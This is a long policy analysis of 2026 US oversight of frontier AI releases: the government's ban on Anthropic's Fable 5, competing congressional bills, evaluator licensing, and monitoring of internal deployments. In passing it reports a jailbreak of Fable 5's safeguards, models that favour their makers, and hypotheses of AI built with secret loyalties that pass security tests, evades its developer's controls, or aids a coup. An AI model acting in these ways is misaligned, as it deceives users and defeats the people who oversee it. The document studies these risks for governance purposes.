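Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies not invited to the White House briefings could not read the final text, and smaller developers complained (Fortune, 2026). In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the text to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large developer that has seen the rules can plan a launch around them, which gives it an advantage over a newcomer that has to guess whether its model is covered.

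The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. The administration does not appear to have published it by early December. The September Accord added promises about auditors but no public standard for releases. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November, and outsiders cannot tell whether the framework applied to those models or what would have happened if one had done badly on a test.

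### What a company could not find out

Ball compares all this with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A statute lists the grounds on which the FDA may reject a drug. The agency must explain in writing what is wrong with it, and the company can appeal, first inside the agency and then in court. The two AI cases had very little of this:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
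|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None | None |
| Evidence | Verbal at first, according to Anthropic | Government tests, unpublished |
| Deadline for a decision | None; the ban applied "until further notice" | None |
| Written reasons | None in the letter | None published |
| Appeal | A lawsuit on narrow grounds | Officially, no decision to appeal against |

The last row may be the most serious for a developer. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler testified that such letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence decision normally gets. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger must make a harder argument, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

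A challenger might have won on the first of these. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner technology inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's parameters or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But skilled people can also reverse engineer finished software, and the rules do not count handing over that software as a release. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to citizens of every country.

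Lawfare adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may now see no reason to decide the question.

A published standard could be simple. After the ban, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft that scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same and the technique was narrow. It might score high on ease of use, since it amounted to asking for a bug fix. Officials and the company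 could still have disagreed about the total score, but they would have been using the same criteria. The draft's weakness is that the companies writing it would also be judged by it.

### The government's case

The government acted three days after Anthropic's model went on sale. Rule-making takes months or years, while a working jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon. If officials had really believed that Fable 5 could give a hostile state the hacking abilities of Mythos, waiting for Congress would have been indefensible. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that the White House was particularly worried about Chinese access.

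Secrecy has some justification too. If the government published a test of hacking ability, developers would know how to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments might learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Officials may also hold intelligence they cannot show to a company that employs many foreign nationals. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had decided the matter, and said the government assesses the risks itself.

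Both arguments support part of what the administration did. An emergency justifies acting before giving full reasons, but it does not explain why the administration still hadn't given them in July, when the models were back on sale. The government can keep test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may last, and how a company can object. Hospitals and banks keep patient and customer records private while working under published rules.

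The ban's scope also fit its stated purpose poorly. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to vetted defenders. This took the most powerful tool for finding flaws away from the people fixing them, a complaint security experts made in an open letter cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Some defenders lost access to the model for two weeks and others for longer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

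Anthropic had reason to suspect that the ban was not only about security. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, as *From oversight to coercion* (2026) recounts. At about the same time, OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract for classified work. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* estimated that the sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not temporarily blocked them.

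The courts have since disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), described the September ruling as still in force in mid-November.

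The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army can reasonably worry about this, because a supplier that can change a model remotely could weaken it during an operation, much as Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers in June. But the same argument applies to every developer that keeps control of its models, and the government used it against the one that had publicly refused its terms.

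The dispute makes the June ban much harder to interpret, because an honest security decision and a punishment would have looked the same from outside. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to hold a model back, which suggests the ban wasn't purely revenge. But the government made a request to OpenAI and discussed it with the company, while it gave Anthropic an order and 90 minutes. Ball thinks Anthropic behaved naively for a company in a political fight, but he also thinks the officials judged a technical question in a hurry and with a grudge.

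Future governments could abuse the same power in cases unrelated to Anthropic. Conner imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. On the day of the ban, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

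### Limits on government and the concentration of power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about the power itself. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. For example, officials who can delay a launch worth billions could privately ask for a model that describes the president more favorably. A developer might well agree, and users would find the change about as hard to detect as a model's bias towards its own maker. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), Kevin Frazier, the defender of fierce competition, objected on similar grounds to the singling out of one company's models.

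Supporters of intervention reply that somebody will decide anyway. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, told Axios that every sport separates the referee from the players, and that the government should have the authority even though it now lacks the skills. This answers the argument that companies should be left alone, but it does not address Cato's narrower point, because a government acting as referee also needs rules that companies can read.

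The Stimson Center opposes restricting access as a long-term policy, whoever does it. When only approved organisations can use the best models, a few companies and agencies gain power over everyone else, and foreign governments learn that Washington can cut them off overnight. Some of those governments may choose Chinese models instead. Stimson would rather put the money and attention into repairing vulnerable software, and notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

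The restrictions also lose their effect quickly. Stimson expects an open model as capable as Mythos within a year, and the administration's framework does not cover open models. A state or criminal that cannot use Fable 5 today could then run something similar on its own computers. "You're only as safe as the least safe model on the market," Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios.

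A delay of some months can still be valuable if people use it to fix things, and Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. The June ban was a poor test of this argument for early intervention because it lasted less than three weeks and, for most of that time, kept the model from many of the defenders who would have used the delay.

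## What would a binding check on frontier releases need?

Congress could write the power that officials improvised in June into law, with published rules for its use. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. By early December, several members of Congress had written bills to create such a power, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which critics found much too weak.

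The main choice is what should happen when nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is. For example, British testers could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended network. Licensing would keep such a model off the market until the developer satisfied an authority, while a power to block would let it go on sale unless the government could make a case against it.

### The bills

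*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July after months of negotiation with her. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded Trahan to support an earlier draft of the July bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three.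 The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a good guide to the details a release rule needs, though its sponsors have since changed some of them.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a Senate bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The two senators were pressing for a vote in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

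Cruz also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. This was probably the bill described in Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

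| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government standards; an order from the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | A government order, but with no binding federal safety standards behind it | Revision of a July bill |
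| AI Safety Board bill | A new board | The board would have 45 days' access | Blocked by Cruz |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal court order, at Commerce's request | Leaked in October |

Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

### Which models and developers the rule covers

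The July version of FRONTIER uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and divides developers by size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to let a licensed evaluator judge whether its precautions were good enough.

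These tiers spare small companies a lot of paperwork. But a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that had raised $15 billion, spent all of it on training and sold nothing would not count as large, unless an affiliated company supplied the revenue. It would avoid both the audit and the licensed evaluator, even though outsiders have particular reason to worry about a company that keeps its best model to itself.

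The July text also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach, but it doesn't account for training becoming more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 7.5 × 10^25 in two years. A new developer could then build an equally dangerous model without being covered.

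The Senate negotiators preferred to cover models with the most advanced capabilities, as Stan (2026) reported in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Capability is closer to what matters, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. It would be simpler to use computing power to decide which models need a test, and the test results to decide what else the developer has to do. The regulator would still need authority to raise or lower the computing threshold.

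### What developers disclose, and when

The safety framework that the July bill requires is mostly the same as California's. Its definition of a serious incident improves more on California's, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control as an incident in itself, and also lists unauthorised access to a model's parameters. A developer would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face under this definition, even though nobody was hurt.

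Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment could wait more than seven weeks and still meet the deadline. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator finds the danger.

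Some of what developers disclose has to stay confidential. A full report on Mythos Preview in April would have included unpatched flaws. The regulator needs those details, while the public needs to know which tests the developer ran, the rough results and who checked them. The July bill lets developers redact what they publish and provides for standards on how they justify the redactions, which is better than leaving the choice entirely to them.

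### Who tests the model

The Senate talks ran into trouble partly over this question. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations instead.

Government evaluators do not depend on the developer for income, and they can use classified information about how hostile states attack computer networks. But they work for an administration, and after the June ban a developer might reasonably fear that officials would test a critic's model more harshly than a supporter's. Private evaluators are further from politics, and several already have experience inside the leading companies. Their difficulty is funding, because the obvious party to pay them is the developer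 whose model they are testing.

Access matters about as much as who does the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. This requires secure access to information that the company does not publish. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how far to trust an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them without verifying it. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

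If a law requires only "an independent audit", a company could comply with one at the bottom of this scale. An auditor who can only send prompts to the finished product may find that it refuses to write an exploit. To learn what happens when the refusals fail, the auditor needs the version without safeguards, which Anthropic already uses in some of its own testing. Training records might reveal hidden behaviour that no prompt triggered. Staff interviews would help the auditor discover whether the company had left out an embarrassing test.

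Each of these makes a leak more likely and takes up the company's time, so demanding all of them for every minor update would be excessive. It would make more sense to tie the level of assurance to what the model can do. A slightly better coding assistant might need only the lowest level, while a model as capable as Mythos would need much more.

### Keeping evaluators independent

The Chilean car inspectors became more lenient when a competitor arrived, and the same could happen in any system where a developer picks its own evaluator. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants the contract again next year would still have a reason to please the developer. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome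 audit (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

The July version of FRONTIER has a better answer, which is to license the evaluators of the largest developers. To get a licence, evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. An evaluator would lose its licence if technology made those methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make.

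That exception is clever because an evaluator protects itself by reporting a problem rather than keeping quiet. But the penalty depends on someone discovering that a verified model was unsafe, and catastrophes are rare. Rare bond defaults protected lenient credit rating agencies in much the same way.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that independent auditors might also help. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported false readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that changed this for a random group of factories. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely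 that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

An AI model's danger is much harder to measure than smoke, and very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign. Still, Congress could copy most of Gujarat's design. Developers would pay into a fund, Commerce would choose the evaluator, and CAISI, its testing office, would repeat some of the evaluations. If CAISI rechecked a random one in five and always recognised a bad evaluation, it would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of catching an evaluator that wrongly passed ten models, without waiting for a disaster.

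### How much risk is acceptable

An evaluator can measure how often a model completes an attack, but that rate alone does not determine whether the model should be sold. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected damage is $15 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance in a case like this, so the result would depend mostly on whose guess the evaluator accepted. Weighing benefits against expected damage also lets a large benefit to customers make up for a danger to people who never bought the model.

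A fixed numerical limit on risk would be stricter and easier to understand, but for now it would look more exact than it was. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets it because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. There is no similar record for AI models that help people attack a power grid.

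That leaves standards based on tests. A regulator could require, for example, that a model's filters withstand 100 hours of attack by expert testers, or that no version on general sale can complete a particular simulated break-in. Such standards are crude, and developers may train their models to pass the tests. But anyone can see whether a model has met a standard, and the regulator can replace a test that stops working.

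Whoever writes the standards has a lot of influence. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to have the government set them, because companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. SAFE would have the government set the standards. The revised FRONTIER still has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have more room to argue about what counts as safe.

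A binding check would also need to settle whether the dangers of rival models excuse a new one. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June partly by naming weaker models that could produce the same demonstration. Under the July FRONTIER bill, information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it from a source that is not a foundation model. This would mostly prevent five companies from each arguing that one more dangerous model makes little difference. But another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's product is public.

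The July bill takes the state laws' list of dangers and adds help with cyber weapons, so it would cover a model that is good at writing exploits for other people. But like those laws, it would not cover cyberattacks that a developer's own managers direct.

### Who can block a release, and on what proof

MONITOR makes approval a condition of release. Hashim and colleagues say this formalises the Trump administration's current approach. SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

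The July version of FRONTIER would let the Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines imminent as "present or impending" and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this would let the Secretary act on a danger that is foreseeable now, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would dispute that reading, but Congress could settle the question in advance by rewriting one sentence.

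Anthropic's draft is much harder to use. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator.

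The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove the danger first, but there is no good reason for the draft to mention only the harm of blocking.

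Suppose that blocking a model for a month costs $3 billion in total, and that the catastrophe officials fear would cost $100 billion. If those are the only costs, blocking is worthwhile when a month on the market carries more than a 3% chance of the catastrophe. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. If a judge applied that test to the catastrophe itself, the government would lose even if the chance of catastrophe were 49%. Most judges would probably ask instead whether a serious risk exists, but a statute should make this clear and indicate roughly how large the risk must be.

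Anthropic's draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that it could therefore make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, thinks a law that overrides the states should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

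Anthropic wrote the draft after the government had given it 90 minutes to obey an order, so it has a good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim also thinks the draft has better rules than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment, and AI research done by AI. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents policies the company has advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

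Still, the draft is much weaker than one would expect from Amodei's call for a power to block. The government could use this power only in an emergency, and only after winning a lawsuit. A court could check the government with less delay if, for example, a judge reviewed an order within days of its taking effect instead of having to approve it first.

The other bills have the opposite weakness. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the regulator, a new Under Secretary with the power to license evaluators. The June letter to Anthropic came from the Commerce Secretary, so the regulator would owe the job to an official who might want to punish a company. A fixed term, or a board with members from both parties, would make it harder for the Secretary to use the regulator against a company.

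### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

If a licensing law sets no deadline, the regulator can block a release by never deciding. The law therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. Treating a missed deadline as approval may let a dangerous model through because the agency is overworked, while treating it as refusal may hold back a harmless model indefinitely. One compromise is to treat a missed deadline as approval unless the evaluator has reported a serious danger.

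The length of the review also matters. The AI Safety Board would have had access for 45 days, and at METR's rate the best models' time horizon grows by about a third in that time. A developer can tolerate a review that long if it starts while the developer is still testing the model, but the burden is much larger if the review starts only when the product is ready to sell.

Reasons and appeals were almost entirely missing in June. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office promised strong government oversight and due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The stalled Senate draft would have let a company challenge a decision in federal court.

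If a statute has no provision on appeals, the general law on federal agencies normally applies. A court then reviews the agency's evidence and asks whether the decision was reasonable, rather than making the decision again itself. The agency would need a written record to defend in court, and that alone would be a large improvement on the June letter. Congress mostly exempted export control decisions from this kind of review, and it would have to be careful not to do the same for AI decisions.

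### Penalties, and what happens after release

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $185 million a day. The minimum fine would be about half of one percent of that, so a developer might treat it as a fee. A penalty set as a share of revenue, as in Europe, would grow with the company. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would probably deter developers more than the fine.

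Oversight must also continue after a model is approved. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, and no evaluator can promise to find every such method beforehand. The July version of FRONTIER would require a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, or publication of its parameters. That seems right, but a model can also become more dangerous without being modified if someone discovers a better way to use it. Developers should have to report such discoveries, and the regulator should be able to tighten the conditions of a release without banning the model.

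None of this helps much once a model's weights are public. Evaluators have to test an open-weight model before it is published and assume that users will remove every safeguard.

### One model under three bills

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can break into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, and wants to sell it to the public with filters that block dangerous requests. Testers get past the filters after two days of work. The model then completes several steps of an attack but never a whole one, much as the British testers found with Fable 5.

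Under MONITOR, the developer cannot release the model until an independent verification organisation has evaluated it and the regulator has approved it. The testers' success against the filters would be a good reason to refuse approval, even though nobody has shown that a real attack would work. The developer could improve the filters and apply again, or sue. Unless the law provided otherwise, a judge would consider only whether the refusal was reasonable, and the developer would probably lose. Companies that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own software would also have to wait, unless the regulator approved a limited release to defenders.

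Under SAFE, government evaluators already inside the company would test the model against a federal standard before the staff began to use it. If the standard required filters to last 100 hours, this model's filters would fail, and the developer would know exactly what to fix. The Commerce Secretary could also block the model as unacceptably dangerous. A lawsuit would probably go much as it would under MONITOR, although a developer that had clearly met the standard and was blocked anyway would have a much stronger case.

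Under Anthropic's draft, evaluations are periodic and a release does not have to wait for the government's approval, so the developer could put the model on sale as planned. If its evaluator considered the danger serious but not imminent, the duty to report within 72 hours would not apply. If the evaluator reported an imminent danger, Commerce would have to assemble its own evidence and go to court. The developer's lawyers would point out that the testers never completed an attack, that the company had already improved the filters, and that hospitals were using the model to find their own flaws. The judge would owe Commerce no deference on these points. The government might well lose, and either side could appeal. Unless a judge issued an emergency order, customers could use the model the whole time.

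The same evidence would therefore probably keep the model off the market under MONITOR and SAFE but leave it on sale under Anthropic's draft. If the model is harmless, the developer would lose some months of sales under MONITOR and SAFE, and some software flaws would stay unfixed for longer. If it is dangerous, Anthropic's draft may stop it only after attackers have used it. For a model with this much hacking ability, acting too late looks worse than delaying a harmless release, because the developer can make up most of its lost sales later but a hospital cannot undo an attack. For a model that showed no unusual abilities in its first tests, the same caution would waste time.

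### What the bills leave open

None of these proposals has a measurable threshold for unacceptable risk. SAFE would leave officials to write one, which may be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and warned that evaluations of severe risk and third-party audits would rely on methods that "do not yet exist". The bills in Congress face the same problem, which is a reason to begin with a few rough tests and improve them every few months rather than wait for a complete science of evaluation.

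Staffing is nearly as difficult. METR has six people at Anthropic alone, and similar teams at all six companies that signed the White House Accord would require 36 people. The government would also need people to write standards, license evaluators, recheck their work and defend decisions in court. AI companies pay such specialists far more than the government ordinarily does. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers, competitive pay and steady funding for a larger CAISI. Without these, SAFE's evaluators might have access to the companies but lack the expertise to understand what they see.

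Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the bills, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable, since CAISI would need time to hire people and write standards. The July version of FRONTIER gave its regulator 180 days for each of three sets of rules, which would be quick for a federal agency.

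If METR's trend held, the length of tasks that the best models can complete would double five times in the eighteen months before most of SAFE applied to anyone. They would go from tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours to tasks that take about 860, or five months of full-time work. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost from the start, but without the standards and evaluators that the bill is meant to provide. Officials were in much the same position when they wrote to Anthropic in June.

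## How could rules reach what a company does out of public view?

A check at release comes too late if a developer misuses a model before selling it, and it never happens if the developer keeps the model to itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before sale suits products whose main danger is to the buyer, such as cars and children's toys. Unlike an unsold toy, an unreleased frontier model can already be used to break into computers, and the people best placed to use it that way work for the company that built it.

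Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who heads an AI company, calling AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He reasoned that they control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

### How long companies use models before selling them

The best-documented case of staff using a model before the public could is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used widely for 105 days before the public could buy a model of its class. GPT-4 took longer to reach the public. OpenAI finished pretraining it about seven months before release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Some of that time presumably went on post-training, so staff would have had the finished model for less than seven months.

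Two cases are too few for an average, and nobody can measure the lag for a model that a company never mentions. But Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and developers have strong commercial reasons to do so. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview made the company's staff about four times as productive on average.

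Staff can also do things with a model that customers can't. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes employees who can rewrite a model's instructions, connect it to other AI systems, or let it change the company's code and start training runs.

California and New York require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper found several gaps in these rules. A developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. If it assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more each day and keeps giving it new tools, the model may be far more capable by March even though no single change looked important.

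European law may reach further. Kwon and Casper argue that a company that connects a model to tools and uses it internally can count as having placed it on the market. But they also found that the detailed report on a model isn't due until the model is placed on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mostly receives a general description of the company's procedures.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

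The most serious hidden misuse would be an attempt to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, analyses this danger. It starts from the premise that a coup normally needs many people's help, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament.

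With advanced AI, a leader could no longer need anyone else's consent, if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed only that leader. This danger comes mainly from heads of government and military commanders, so giving the state full control of the best models would not remove it.

The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it serves them while appearing to serve its users. For example, a developer might supply an army with autonomous-weapons software that passes every security test and later turns against the government. Because companies increasingly use models to build the next ones, such a model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors without further orders.

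Davidson and colleagues also worry that a small group could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. The group could use it to gain power step by step until they were able to stage a coup.

The full scenarios require AI well beyond today's, and the first two also require armies and governments to give it a lot of authority. Weaker versions are already possible. Anthropic briefly had close to exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which could find thousands of unknown flaws. Finke and Casper found that several companies' models play down their makers' scandals, which shows that a model can favour its maker without its users noticing, whether or not anyone intended it.

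### Regular assessments

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wants the most capable models inside each company assessed "regularly (say, quarterly)", whether or not they are for sale, instead of treating release as the main safety checkpoint. She told Axios that companies are under so much pressure to launch quickly that any test required before release could easily be rushed.

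This would make it hard to hide a model for long. It also has a voluntary precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The study covered 16 February to 16 March. Mythos Preview went into wide use at Anthropic eight days into that period, so an assessment on this timetable can reach a model weeks before the public hears of it. But a company with something to hide could decline to take part unless the law required it. Toner would like a technically capable government agency to be involved.

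Scheduled assessments can miss new models, because a company could start using one the day after the assessors leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report certain test results after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Developers would also need safeguards strong enough for both the current model and the next one.

Testing a model once before staff can use it, as the SAFE Act would require, is a useful addition to repeated assessment but cannot replace it. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use, after Anthropic's 24-hour review.

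The larger problem is that assessing what a model can do won't show what managers have told it to do. Charnock and colleagues would therefore also ask which tasks internal models perform, how long they run without human direction, who may use them, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some answers could help competitors. If a company announced it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, which seems a reasonable compromise.

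### A duty to sell

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use themselves. This is the most direct remedy for exclusive access, since a potential victim could buy the same model for its own defence.

The duty conflicts badly with withholding dangerous models, which protects people from criminals. In April 2026 it would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview to everyone while nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, or to stop using it, even to find those flaws. Selling models does, however, protect people from the developer. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models concentrates power and gives society less chance to understand what is coming.

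One compromise would let a company withhold a dangerous model if it accepts the same limits on its own use. If outsiders may use the model only to find and fix security flaws, the company's staff may use it only for that and for testing the model itself. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview for general research until June. That would be a serious loss, and it would tempt a company to declare a model safe too early, so someone outside the company would have to decide when it is safe.

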